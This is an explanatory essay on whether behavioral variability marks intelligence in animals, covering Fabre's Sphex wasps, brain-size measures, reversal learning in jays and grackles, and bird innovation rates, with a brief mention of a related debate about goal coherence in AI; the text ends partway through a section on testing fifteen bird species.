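# Behavioral variability as a marker of intelligence: what animal research shows, and what it implies for AI

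## The question and the kinds of variability it involves

Behavioral variability is how much behavior differs, either between occasions in the same animal or between animals of the same species. People often take it as a sign of intelligence, because an animal that adapts and improvises seems cleverer than one that mechanically repeats the same routine whatever happens. Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of how different species take in, store and act on information, have tested parts of this idea on animals from wasps to chimpanzees. Their answers depend a good deal on which kind of variability they measured and how they decided which species count as intelligent.

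### The Sphex story

The standard example of rigid behavior is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyzes a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes down alone, comes back up and pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was below. She came out, brought it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

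The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the experiment in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) and compared the wasp's routine to computer subroutines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted Wooldridge's passage from 1973 onward, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter included it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the word to ask whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

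In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that people who retold it had left out results that didn't fit. Fabre's own results were mixed. At a second colony, the wasps learned after two or three trials to drag the cricket straight in. At a third site the next day, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre, who rejected evolution and believed that instincts were fixed, classed the flexible wasps as a minority without saying why. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tried the test on another *Sphex* species. Their wasp went through the routine four times on one day and seven times on another before dragging the prey in.

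Wooldridge's likely source was *The Science of Life* (1931), a popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The book reports the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check for readers who knew little about insects.

Later tests were just as mixed. In 1941 the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends got a related wasp, *Ammophila adriaansei*, to repeat the visit up to twenty times before she changed her routine. In 1959 Walter Teschner got only three or four repeats from *Ammophila sabulosa*. He also noticed that some of these wasps use the trip inside to turn around and get into position to pull the prey in. In a more systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions around the entrance, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated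 the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backward.

Twelve wasps out of 31 is a substantial share, so the behavior Fabre described is real. But the test covers one short step in a nesting cycle that lasts for days, and rigidity in that step is poor evidence about the rest. The anecdote is still repeated despite the correction. NC State University's *Case Study*, a page for entomology students, presents Fabre's experiment as a classic illustration of innate behavior, though it adds that some wasps of a related species drag the prey in.

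Jeremy Field and his colleagues followed *Ammophila* wasps on a heath in southern England and published the results in 2025. The mothers keep several nests at once, each with a single larva, and return to each one days later with more food. According to the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, a mother can remember the locations of up to nine nests, feeds her young in order of age without checking them again, and can adjust the order when one dies. The University of Exeter reported that only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. Mothers made more mistakes in the feeding order when they had more young.

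According to the university's statement, the wasps also remember *what* they fed each larva, which goes further than the abstract. When the researchers swapped in a larger first caterpillar, mothers waited longer before bringing more food, but they decided this by checking inside the nest again, not by remembering the caterpillar.

How much does such a look matter? Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered paralyzed caterpillars to wild *Ammophila pubescens* at different points in the cycle. Of 25 wasps arriving to inspect a nest, 22 refused the gift. Of 25 that had just finished inspecting, often less than a minute later, 21 took it. The researchers conclude that acceptance depends on what the wasp learns inside. That is plausible, but a wasp that ran through a fixed sequence of inspecting and then provisioning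 would show the same switch. Baerends has the better evidence on this point. He changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, Keijzer reports, and found that mothers adjusted their later deliveries to what they had found. (These inspections are also separate from the brief visit that Fabre interrupted, which comes just before the wasp pulls her prey in.)

### Placing species on a scale

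Testing whether smarter animals behave more variably first requires deciding which animals are smarter. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) uses the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition as the ways individuals process, store and act on information from their environment. Cognitive capability is then how well a species or an individual solves a range of problems. Researchers have often measured brains instead, because giving the same problems to an ostrich and an orangutan is hard.

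The simplest measure is absolute brain size. It puts the elephant well above humans, with a brain of 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three to four times the mass of ours. Large bodies need large brains to run them, however, so many researchers prefer relative brain size: how far a species' brain lies above or below what its body size predicts. One common version is the encephalization quotient, or EQ. In the formula that Harry Jerison proposed for mammals, with both masses in grams,

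EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

The predicted brain mass for a 65-kilogram person is about 194 grams, but the actual mass is around 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of about 7. The African elephant's EQ is 1.3, close to that of a squirrel or a camel, according to the figures in *The elephant brain in numbers*.

That ranking places humans high, but it misorders some other species. Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than gorillas but lower cognitive ability, which *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites as a problem for the measure. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted cognitive ability across nonhuman primates better than EQ did. The objection to using absolute brain size, set out in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, is that a bigger body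 takes up more of the brain's processing, so if two species have brains of equal size, the smaller-bodied one should have more processing to spare.

Birds show the opposite pattern to Deaner's primates. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, reports that rates of innovation and tool use in birds rise with relative brain size but do not correlate with absolute size, because large-bodied groups such as ostriches, emus and turkeys do poorly. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that relative brain size also predicted problem-solving success across 39 carnivore species, though the review calls the link between brain size and cognition "highly controversial".

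Relative brain size is also difficult to use statistically. *Whatever you want* points out that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primates. Relative brain size measures only the remainder, and researchers disagree on how to calculate it. *Why big brains?* describes objections to both of the usual methods.

So far, it is unclear whether neuron count is a better measure than brain size, although neurons do the processing and some brains pack them more tightly than others. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* cites support from guppies bred for different brain sizes and a failure to find the effect in laboratory mice, and describes the evidence as ambiguous even for primates.

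The alternative is to measure performance directly, with several different tests. If species that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single number, the general factor, can summarize what the scores have in common. Deaner and colleagues found such a factor across nine types of task in 24 primate genera. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland used field reports instead of tests. For each species, they counted published cases of innovation, tool use, social learning, tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or enclosed food). All five measures were correlated across species, while diet breadth, fruit eating and group size formed a separate cluster.

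So there is some reason to speak of more and less capable primates in general, though the general factor leaves much of the variation unexplained. In humans and other mammals, it usually explains around 40% of the variance in a battery of tests, according to Lefebvre. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, reanalyzed individual scores from seven primate species on 17 tasks, and needed a factor for the type of task as well as one for the species. A shared factor also doesn't have to mean a shared cause. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* raises the possibility that the correlations across primate species are spurious, and do not come from common mechanisms as they do in humans. On some tasks, the expected ranking of species does not appear. One review of short-term memory tests in mammals, birds and bees, cited in *One Biology and the Status of Humans*, found that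 monkeys and apes did no better than other animals.

Brain measures and behavioral measures are correlated, but only weakly. According to Lefebvre, brain size explains 13 to 18% of the variance in the primate cognitive measures and 13.4% of the variance in the variety of technical innovations in bird families.

Circularity is a more awkward problem for this question. Innovation is one of the five components of Reader and his colleagues' general factor, and it is also one of the things people mean by variable behavior. Species that score as more capable on this factor will therefore be more variable partly by definition. A fair test needs a measure of capability that excludes that variability.

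### Six things called variability

Researchers also use the vocabulary inconsistently. *Behavioral flexibility* (Lea, Chow and colleagues, 2020) counted 1,867 publications up to the end of 2018 that used the term in its title, and found that researchers had applied it to learning in general, differences between populations, problem solving and innovation. At least six things need separate names.

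- Behavioral flexibility is changing behavior when circumstances change. Great tits near a major airport, for instance, vary their watchfulness with the aircraft noise. A common laboratory test is reversal learning, in which the experimenter swaps the rewarded and unrewarded options after the animal has learned them.
- Innovation is a new behavior, or an old behavior used on a new problem. In 1921 people near Southampton saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps to drink the cream, and by 1949 observers had noted it in hundreds of places.
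- Exploration diversity is the number of different actions an animal tries on a new object or problem. A spotted hyena that finds meat in a latched box may bite the box, push it, flip it and dig at it.
- Individuals can differ from each other in lasting ways. Eurasian oystercatchers have three techniques for opening mussels, and of 28 marked birds all but one stuck to a single technique. Repeatability, the share of behavioral variance in a population that comes from such lasting differences, would be very high here.
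- Unpredictability is the variation left in one individual's behavior after its average and its responses to known conditions are taken out. European shags differ widely in how closely they return to the same patch of sea: the overlap between a bird's trips ran from 0.06 to 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that scatter may be a response to weather or fish, and only the rest would count as unpredictability.
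- Inconsistent choice is choice that fits no single ranking of outcomes. Gray jays choosing between stores of raisins have preferred a first option to a second and the second to a third, without preferring the first to the third.

An animal can show a lot of one kind of variability and little of another. Chimpanzees account for 60% of the innovations in the primate records that Lefebvre describes, and their innovation rate is about four standard deviations above the primate average even after a correction for how much researchers study them. But in experiments by Davis and colleagues that Lea and colleagues summarize, captive chimpanzees readily gave up a simple habit, using one of two handles on a puzzle box, and were much more reluctant to give up a complicated one, which involved two successive doors and an obstacle. Field reports on a species and laboratory trials on individuals are very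 different kinds of evidence, so this contrast is only suggestive. Still, chimpanzees would seem highly variable to a researcher who measured only innovation, and might well seem rigid to one who saw only the second puzzle box.

The question has come up in AI because some arguments about the dangers of advanced systems assume that systems pursue a goal more single-mindedly as they become more intelligent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein challenged that assumption in 2023, partly with a small survey. People in the survey rated more intelligent creatures as less coherent, meaning less consistent in the goals they seem to act on.

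## Flexibility: changing behavior when conditions change

Researchers have measured behavioral flexibility in several ways, and an animal that does well on one measure can do badly on another. Whether more capable animals are also more flexible therefore depends a good deal on the test.

### Competing meanings

Lea and colleagues trace the term "flexibility" in comparative cognition back to 1969, when Frank Poirier used it for Nilgiri langurs, monkeys of southern India. Different troops ate different foods, partly because they had learned different traditions about which foods were acceptable. Many ethologists then explained behavior by fixed instincts, and Poirier wanted to show how much of it was learned. In this sense, flexibility covers any learning that helps an animal adapt to its surroundings, which is most of animal cognition.

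Later researchers narrowed the term in different ways. Some measure flexibility by reversal learning, and others by whether an animal can work out how to get food out of a puzzle box. Comparisons across many species have relied on published reports of innovations, and some have used relative brain size as a stand-in for flexibility. Using brain size this way makes it impossible to test whether large-brained species are more flexible.

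Different measures of flexibility often give different results. Rats isolated early in life solve a problem as well as other rats do, but are worse at learning its reversal. Among common mynas in Australia, those that were good at solving new problems were not reliably good at reversals.

Audet and Lefebvre argued in 2017 that the term "flexibility" covers traits that are not equivalent, a point that Lea and colleagues also discuss. For example, persistence helps an animal with a puzzle box, because the first few attempts usually fail, but in a reversal test it is an error to persist with the old choice. Of the four great apes, orangutans are the best at reaching around a transparent barrier to get food, a common test of self-control, but the worst at a food puzzle that requires repeated innovation. In the studies that Audet and Lefebvre reviewed, most of them on birds, puzzle solving and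 reversal learning tended to be either unrelated or negatively related.

Audet and Lefebvre concluded that behavioral ecologists should drop the term "flexibility" and name the task instead. Lea and colleagues prefer to keep the term and define it more precisely. Either way, saying that one species is more flexible than another means little without naming the test used.

Some measures do correlate, at least when the tasks are alike. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* gave pheasant chicks two color problems, green against blue and yellow against pink, and then reversed which color was rewarded in each. A single factor could explain performance on all four tasks, so some chicks may simply be faster learners. But all four tasks used color cues and a food reward, and the result doesn't extend to puzzle boxes.

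### Reversal learning

Reversal learning is the most standardized of these tests. In each trial of one version, a bird chooses one of two tubes, one light gray and one dark gray. At first, the food is always in the same tube, say, the dark gray one. Once the bird has chosen correctly in 17 of its last 20 trials, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, the experimenter starts putting the food in the light gray tube instead. The only sign of the change is that the dark gray tube is now empty. The bird's score is the number of trials it then needs to get 17 out of 20 right again.

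In serial reversal learning, the experimenter repeatedly moves the food back and forth between tubes of different colors. An animal that has learned only which color has the food must unlearn this at every reversal. If it learns the more general rule that the food sometimes moves, it can switch after finding one tube empty and make only one error per reversal.

In *Serial reversal learning and the evolution of behavioral flexibility in three species*, Bond, Kamil and Balda (2007) gave the serial task to three members of the crow family: pinyon jays, which are highly social; Clark's nutcrackers, which are fairly solitary and specialize in remembering locations; and western scrub jays, which are generalists. All three species improved over successive reversals, and practice with colors carried over to locations and vice versa, which suggests that the birds had learned a general strategy. Pinyon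 jays made the fewest errors after reversals, and their advantage was clearest in the first session after each one. The species did not differ in how fast they learned the original problem, so pinyon jays seem to be better at dropping an old choice, not just quicker learners.

As Bond and colleagues note, this is consistent with an evolutionary link between flexibility and complex social life, but three species are too few to separate the effect of sociality from the effects of other differences, such as memory. According to Benedict et al. (2023), several studies have found that animals with better memory often do worse on tests of flexibility. If the same applies to nutcrackers, their extra errors may be a drawback of a specialized memory, and would be weak evidence about their overall cognitive ability.

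Many species get faster with practice over repeated reversals, so this improvement is not a reliable sign of an especially capable species. McCune and Barve (2026) list rats, guppies and poison frogs as examples in *Flexibility training does not increase behavioral diversity of Florida scrub-jays*.

Can researchers rank species by combining results from different laboratories? Probably not at present. *Flexible behavior or flexible methods?*, a systematic review of 206 studies from 2014 to 2023, found that 99% of them tested only one of eight broad groups of animals, such as birds, rodents or fishes. Any comparison between groups therefore has to set one team's procedure against another's, and the procedures differ a lot:

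- Humans face the strictest criterion for having learned the task. An earlier version of *Flexible behavior or flexible methods?* puts the typical threshold at 90% correct, against 80–84% for birds, fishes and invertebrates.
- Nearly all studies of fishes, invertebrates, amphibians and reptiles use a single reversal, so these animals rarely get the chance to show that they can improve. Studies of humans and other primates use several reversals much more often.
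- Two-thirds of the studies of amphibians and reptiles kept training the animals after they had learned the first problem. Fewer than 30% of studies in other groups did this.

A species looks slower under a stricter threshold. This makes comparisons with people especially hard to interpret, though monkeys have outdone humans on at least one switching task. According to *Task dependent reversal learning dynamics* (2021), differences between reversal tests may come from the type of stimulus, such as shape or color, rather than from cognitive flexibility. Bond and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving all three species the same tasks themselves, which few studies do.

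### The grackle experiments

Corina Logan, Dieter Lukas and their colleagues tested whether experience can make an animal more flexible. They studied great-tailed grackles, birds that have spread rapidly in North America and do well in towns. They caught wild grackles in Tempe, Arizona, and gave 19 of them the test with gray tubes. Eight birds, the trained group, repeated reversals until they passed two in a row within 50 trials each, which took six to eight reversals. The other eleven had a single reversal and then a similar number of trials with two yellow tubes that both held food. The trained birds needed a median of 75 trials for their first reversal and 40 for their last.

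The researchers then tested birds from both groups on two puzzle boxes, one plastic and one made from a log, though not every bird took both tests. Each box had four ways to get food, and once a bird had mastered one, the researchers closed it. Trained grackles were quicker to try another way and solved more of the four. The control birds had spent a similar time choosing between tubes, so familiarity with the aviary and the experimenters can't easily explain the difference. The training seems to have changed how the birds dealt with blocked options in general.

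What exactly had changed? Lukas, McCune and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility*, fitted a model with two parameters to every choice the birds made. The first parameter, φ, is the rate at which a bird updates its associations. After each choice, the association A between the chosen tube and food becomes

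A(new) = (1 − φ) × A(old) + φ × payoff,

where the payoff is 1 for food and 0 for an empty tube. The second parameter, λ, is the bird's sensitivity to what it has learned. The probability of choosing tube 1 is

P(1) = e^(λA₁) ÷ (e^(λA₁) + e^(λA₂)).

When λ is zero, the bird chooses at random. When λ is large, it nearly always takes the tube with the stronger association, even if the difference is slight.

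During training, average φ rose from 0.03 to 0.07, and average λ fell from 4.2 to 3.2. Both changes help after a swap. The researchers assume that the old tube has an association of 0.7 at that point and the new one 0.1. A bird with the earlier λ has about a 7% chance of choosing the right tube first, and a bird with the later λ has about a 13% chance. If it finds food there, the association rises from 0.1 to 0.127 with the earlier φ and to 0.163 with the later one. These steps are small, which is why even trained grackles took dozens of trials. In the first 20 trials of a reversal, birds chose correctly 25% of the time at the start of the experiment, and trained birds chose correctly 35% of the time at the end.

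The updating rate, φ, mattered more for the score than λ did. In the first reversal, a grackle whose φ was 0.01 higher than another's needed about ten fewer trials, while λ made no clear difference.

The trained birds also reached similar scores in different ways. A grackle named Burrito ended with a high φ and a low λ (0.08 and 2.1), switching early after a swap but still checking the empty tube now and then. Habanero, with 0.06 and 4.8, took longer to switch and then rarely chose the wrong tube. A researcher who counted only trials to criterion would call both birds flexible, although Burrito's behavior was more variable for most of the test.

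The link between these parameters and performance on the puzzle boxes is less clear. Grackles with either a very low or a very high λ solved more options than those in between. Lukas and colleagues suggest that birds with a low λ explore more, while those with a high λ waste less time on a closed option. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis had only 15 birds for one box and 12 for the other, so the U-shaped pattern could easily fail to replicate.

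McCune and Barve gave serial reversal training to wild Florida scrub-jays, a threatened species, using feeders in different places. They recorded which foods the jays ate and which small habitats they used before and after the training. The training did not increase the birds' behavioral diversity. The researchers managed to train only nine jays, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, practice at tracking rewards does not necessarily make an animal's everyday behavior more varied.

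If a few weeks of experience can nearly halve a grackle's score, a difference between two species may partly reflect the past experience of the animals tested. However, the trained grackles' final scores were still within the range that untrained birds showed on their only reversal, so training did not take them beyond what the species could already do.

### A model of flexible problem solving

Lea and colleagues begin their attempt at a more precise definition by distinguishing what an animal has learned from what it does. Their model represents the learning as a *response strength* for each thing the animal might do, such as pushing or pulling a lever. The strengths lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Observers see only the animal's responses, not these strengths. A separate rule converts the strengths into the probability of each response.

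The learning rule multiplies a response's strength by 1 + a if the response brings a reward and by 1 − b if it fails. The model then rescales all the strengths so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are ten possible responses, each with a strength of 0.1, and both a and b are 0.1. One reward raises the successful response to 0.11, or about 0.109 after rescaling, and the other nine fall to about 0.099. If the response fails instead, its strength falls to about 0.091 after rescaling and the others rise to about 0.101.

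Flexibility comes in at the next step, through a parameter called u. The model converts each strength into a position on the standard bell curve, shifts that position by u, and converts it back. Written with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the rule is

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + u),

and the model again rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When u is zero, probabilities equal strengths. When u is negative, weak responses lose proportionally more than strong ones, which exaggerates the differences between them. When u is positive, the differences shrink, and the animal keeps producing responses that it has little reason to make.

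Lea and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of three values of u. The simulated animal had ten possible responses, one of which worked. Once it had made the correct response nine times out of ten, a different response became the correct one.

| u | Responses needed, first problem | Strength of correct response at that point | Responses needed after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 66.0 | 0.638 | 85.6 |
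| 0 | 95.3 | 0.818 | 130.3 |
| 1 | 167.4 | 0.978 | 193.3 |

Learning was fastest both times with a negative u, the setting that exaggerates differences. Lea and colleagues describe this setting as producing more exploration early and faster convergence later. This happens because the shift keeps weak responses improbable, so a single lucky success doesn't make one dominant. Once a response is clearly ahead, its probability rises faster than its strength.

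The early exploration is less distinctive than this suggests, because the final rescaling raises all the weak responses together and only their relative strengths matter. If one response has a strength of 0.2 and the other nine share the rest equally, its probability is about 0.28 when u is −1, 0.20 when u is 0 and 0.15 when u is 1. Every simulated animal explores at the start because all ten responses begin equally likely. The fast learner then acts on small differences in strength as soon as rewards produce them.

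This also explains why the learner with u at −1 needs less learning to behave well. An average strength of 0.638 for the correct response gives that response a probability of about 0.89. With u at 1, the average strength is 0.978, but the same equations give a probability of only about 0.66. This slower learner has nearly all its response strength on the correct response but still often makes other responses, so it gets nine out of ten right partly by luck.

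The fast learner has another advantage when the correct response changes, because its unused responses have kept some strength. The response that is about to become correct starts at a strength of 0.046, compared with 0.006 for the slow learner. Each reward raises strength by a tenth or less, so that head start saves many trials. Lea and colleagues conclude more generally that flexibility may depend on what an animal knows but is not currently expressing in its behavior.

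A second set of simulations used a simplified squirrel puzzle box, in which a nut falls out when the animal moves a lever the right way. Two responses worked. One was likely at first but slow to strengthen with reward, and the other was unlikely at first but quick to strengthen. To get 60 nuts, the simulated squirrel needed an average of 83.3 responses when u was −1, 103.9 when u was 0 and 130.5 when u was 1. When u was −1, it almost always settled on the response that had been likely at first. When u was 1, it more often settled on the one that strengthened quickly, and the outcomes were more mixed.

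Lea and colleagues acknowledge that u captures flexibility only in part. A negative u speeds up both first learning and reversal, and they could not find a way to make u affect one without the other. Pinyon jays, however, did better than the other two species after reversals without learning the first problem any faster, and a difference in u alone would not produce that pattern. The model also leaves out animals' tendency to repeat a response just because they have made it often, which could matter a great deal in a reversal test.

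### Why flexible behavior can be predictable

In the squirrel simulation, the fastest learner, with u at −1, was also the least variable. By the end of training, its average response strengths corresponded to a 0.988 probability of using a single method. With u at 1, the probabilities were 0.52 for one working method, 0.27 for the other and about 0.21 for responses that had never produced a nut. A researcher who treated varied behavior as the sign of flexibility would have misjudged which simulated squirrel was most flexible.

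Some laboratory animals that master serial reversals come to follow a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. They repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. Lukas and colleagues point out in an earlier draft of their paper that the most recent experience then completely determines the next choice. Suppose the food moves between two tubes every 20 trials. Over a long session the animal chooses each tube half the time, so someone who saw only the totals might think it was choosing at random. Someone who knew where the food was on each trial could predict 19 of every 20 choices, and could predict them all if they also knew the rule.

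So an animal can change its behavior often and still be highly predictable. If it tracks changing rewards well, an observer who knows the rewards can easily predict its choices, even though they look erratic to someone who doesn't. The choices that remain hard to predict, such as Burrito's occasional visits to the empty tube, come from low sensitivity to learned associations rather than from fast updating.

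Wild-caught animals seem to keep more of this scatter than laboratory animals. Lukas and colleagues suggest that laboratory conditions are stable and cues are reliable, so a single failure is good evidence that something has changed. In the wild, a feeding place may be empty once and full the next time, so abandoning it after one failure would often be a mistake. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in the grackles, but it fits the model, in which averaging over many trials works better than reacting to the last one when rewards are unreliable.

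### When slower reversal is better

In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) found that pheasants that survived after release had been about 30% slower to reverse than those that died. Pheasants suit this kind of test because breeders can raise them under identical conditions and then release them. The researchers tested chicks at four to five weeks old, using the location of hidden mealworms in one year and the color around them in the next. They released the birds at ten weeks, and 76 of the 154 were still alive 60 days later. If quick reversal were simply a sign of a better mind, one might expect the faster birds to have survived longer.

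The effect was similar in size in both years, but when the researchers analyzed the years separately, it was statistically significant only in the first. The scoring also has a weakness, because Madden and colleagues measured how much each chick improved between its first 15 and last 15 choices after the reversal. A chick that caught on within the first few choices would have had little room to improve and would have counted as slow. This probably affected few scores, since the researchers report that only a few birds had stopped making errors by the end, but it makes the label "slow" less certain.

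Madden and colleagues suggest that slow reversers may have lived longer because inflexibility was useful on the farm. Its feeders stayed in place and never ran out, so a pheasant could do well by learning one good spot and sticking to it. They caution that flexibility may reduce survival only on managed land like this. There is little support for another explanation, that fast reversers, which had been slightly more exploratory as chicks, could have wandered away from the release pen, where food was plentiful and a fence kept foxes out. Exploration scores did not predict survival, and among the survivors fast reversers did not visit more feeders.

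Other species don't show a consistent benefit either. Lea and colleagues cite studies of spotted bowerbirds and gray mouse lemurs in which performance on cognitive tests didn't predict measures of fitness. According to *Task dependent reversal learning dynamics*, a preference that is hard to reverse may even make it easier for an animal to move on to a new food when several kinds are available.

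## Innovation: doing something new

An animal innovates when it does something new, rather than switching between options it already knows, as in a reversal test. Wild animals innovate rarely and unpredictably, so researchers have mostly collected chance observations from journals and compared them across species. These comparisons provide most of the evidence linking innovation to large brains.

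### From field notes to innovation rates

Reader, Morand-Ferron and Flynn (2016), in *Animal and human innovation*, discuss a definition of innovation as "a new or modified learned behaviour not previously found in the population". The word "learned" rules out accidents that the animal never repeats. The end of the definition means that only the first case counts. If a second blue tit worked out for itself how to open a milk bottle, that would not be another innovation. Without this rule, species whose members copy each other would get credit for the same invention many times over. Experimenters who give animals puzzles usually use a looser standard, in which the behavior only has to be new to the individual, as Rawlings and Reader explain in *What is innovation?*

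Most of the bird data come from a collection that Louis Lefebvre and his colleagues at McGill University began in the 1990s. It draws on the short notes about odd behavior that ornithological journals have long published, and for which *British Birds* has its own section. By 2009, when Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues published *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, the collection held 2,182 reports from 64 journals, covering 803 species in 76 families. A report qualified if it contained wording such as "novel", "unusual" or "not noted before".

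Overington and colleagues sorted the reports into twelve categories and grouped nearly all of these into two broad types. In a food-type innovation, the bird eats something new but gets it in its usual way. For example, killdeer (a kind of shorebird) have eaten live frogs, and Bonaparte's gulls have eaten walnut meal. In a technical innovation, the bird gets food in a new way. House sparrows have opened a bus station door by setting off its automatic sensor, herring gulls have killed small rabbits by dropping them on rocks, and green jays have used twigs as probes and levers. The person who made the final classifications did not know which species each report described.

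Raw counts of these reports mostly reflect how much attention a family gets. In Overington and colleagues' data, the number of scientific papers about a family accounted for 75% of the variance in its number of innovation reports. Overington and colleagues therefore fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the number of reports from the logarithm of the number of papers, and defined a family's innovation rate as its distance above or below this line.

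Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the fitted line is

log₁₀(expected reports) = 0.5 × log₁₀(papers).

A family with 10,000 papers should then have 100 reports, and a family with 100 papers should have 10. If the first family actually has 50 reports, its innovation rate is log₁₀(50) − log₁₀(100), or about −0.30. If the second has 20, its rate is log₁₀(20) − log₁₀(10), or about +0.30. The second family comes out as more innovative, although it has fewer than half as many reports. Simply dividing reports by papers would overcorrect here: of two families exactly on the line, the less studied one would score ten times higher. (Overington and colleagues also rescaled the distances by their estimated error, which this example leaves out.)

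Correcting for how much people study each animal substantially changes some rankings. Macaques are among the top primates by raw count but drop out of the top group after the correction, according to Lefebvre's 2013 review. Orangutans stay near the top, at 3.5 standard deviations above the primate average, a little below chimpanzees. Among birds, the genus of ravens and crows is more than eight standard deviations above the average, by far the highest of any genus.

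### Links with brain size and neuron number

In the first of these studies, Lefebvre and colleagues (1997), in *Feeding innovations and forebrain size in birds*, collected 196 feeding innovations from North America and 126 from the British Isles. They corrected the counts for the number of species in each order, a broader grouping than the family. Orders with high innovation rates in one region tended to have them in the other too, and these orders also had larger forebrains for their body size. (The forebrain includes the areas most involved in learning and decisions.)

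One worry about this result was that ornithologists might watch birds they consider clever more closely, or write about them more readily. Nicolakakis and Lefebvre (2000) tried to test this using reports of unusual nests. The same bias should affect these reports, but nesting depends less on learning than feeding does, so any effect of intelligence should be weaker or absent. They gathered 507 feeding innovations and 176 nesting innovations from northwestern Europe. Relative forebrain size predicted feeding innovations but not nesting ones. This is a good reply to the objection, though with only about a third as many nesting reports, they could have missed a weak link between forebrain size and nesting innovation.

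Reader and Laland (2002), in *Social Intelligence, Innovation, and Enhanced Brain Size in Primates*, extended the method to primates, for which researchers have compiled a little over 500 innovations. Rates of innovation, tool use and social learning all rose with the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. These correlations don't show what causes what. Navarrete, Reader and colleagues, in *The co-evolution of innovation and technical intelligence in primates*, note that large brains may allow animals to innovate, that the benefits of innovating may have favored larger brains, and that both could be true.

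Overington and colleagues then asked which innovations account for the link in birds. The number of categories a family's innovations covered predicted its relative brain size better than the total number of innovations did. Technical innovations also predicted brain size much better than food-type innovations did. That makes sense if new techniques are harder to come up with than new foods, since a bird can often eat an unfamiliar food using its everyday movements. Most of the differences between families are still unexplained.

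Healy and Rowe had warned in 2007 that combining brain measurements from different sources could introduce errors. To address this, Overington and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1,197 species whose skulls one researcher had measured by a single method, and reached the same conclusions.

In *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) counted neurons instead of measuring brain size. They broke brain tissue down into loose cell nuclei suspended in liquid, stained the nuclei that came from neurons and counted samples under a microscope. This gave them neuron counts for 111 bird species. They compared the counts for 99 of these species with the innovation reports, leaving out owls because people rarely see nocturnal birds feeding.

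Species with more neurons had more innovations, particularly technical ones, after the researchers controlled for research effort, geographic range, city living and some other factors. Neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that performs many of the functions of the mammalian cortex, predicted innovation better than neurons in the brainstem. More innovative species had fewer neurons per milligram, since density tends to fall as bird brains get larger.

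Their results also help explain why researchers have disagreed about absolute and relative brain size. According to Sol and colleagues, crows and parrots have large brains because the pallium has gained so many neurons, which makes their brains large both in absolute terms and relative to their bodies. Other birds have big brains mainly because they have big bodies. The greater adjutant, a stork, has a brain of about 34 grams, the largest in the researchers' dataset, but it ranks about 300th of 1,976 species once they adjust for body size.

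Neuron counts may also be the only reasonable way to compare birds with mammals. The brains of songbirds and parrots hold about twice as many neurons as those of similarly sized primates, according to *Bird brains*, a commentary on whether absolute brain size matters.

The bird studies are not fully independent, because they all use successive versions of the same collection of reports. Any bias in the reports that the corrections miss will affect all the studies. A better check is to catch birds and test whether the species with high innovation rates are good at solving new problems.

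### Testing fifteen species in captivity

Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) did this with 203 birds of 15 species in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*. They caught birds of 13 species, including blue jays and starlings, around a field station in Millbrook, New York, and added domesticated zebra finches and canaries. All 15 species are passerines, the order that includes about half of all bird species, and all except the eastern phoebe are songbirds.

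Each bird had to get food out of four closed containers. It had to pull or knock a cork lid out of a flask, flip the lid off a box, tear through a foil cover, and pull a stick to drag a container out of an enclosure. The birds had no training on these problems and got up to ten five-minute trials on each. A bird's score was the average number of trials it needed, with a failure counted as 11. Between 80 and 139 birds solved each problem. Luck probably played only a small part, because when the researchers gave birds a problem they had already solved, the birds solved it again in 401 of 419 cases.

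The same birds took three other tests. For self-control, they had to reach food inside a transparent cylinder through an open end, without first pecking at the wall in front of the food. For associative learning, they had to learn whether a yellow or a green container held food. The next day, the researchers switched which color held food to test reversal learning.

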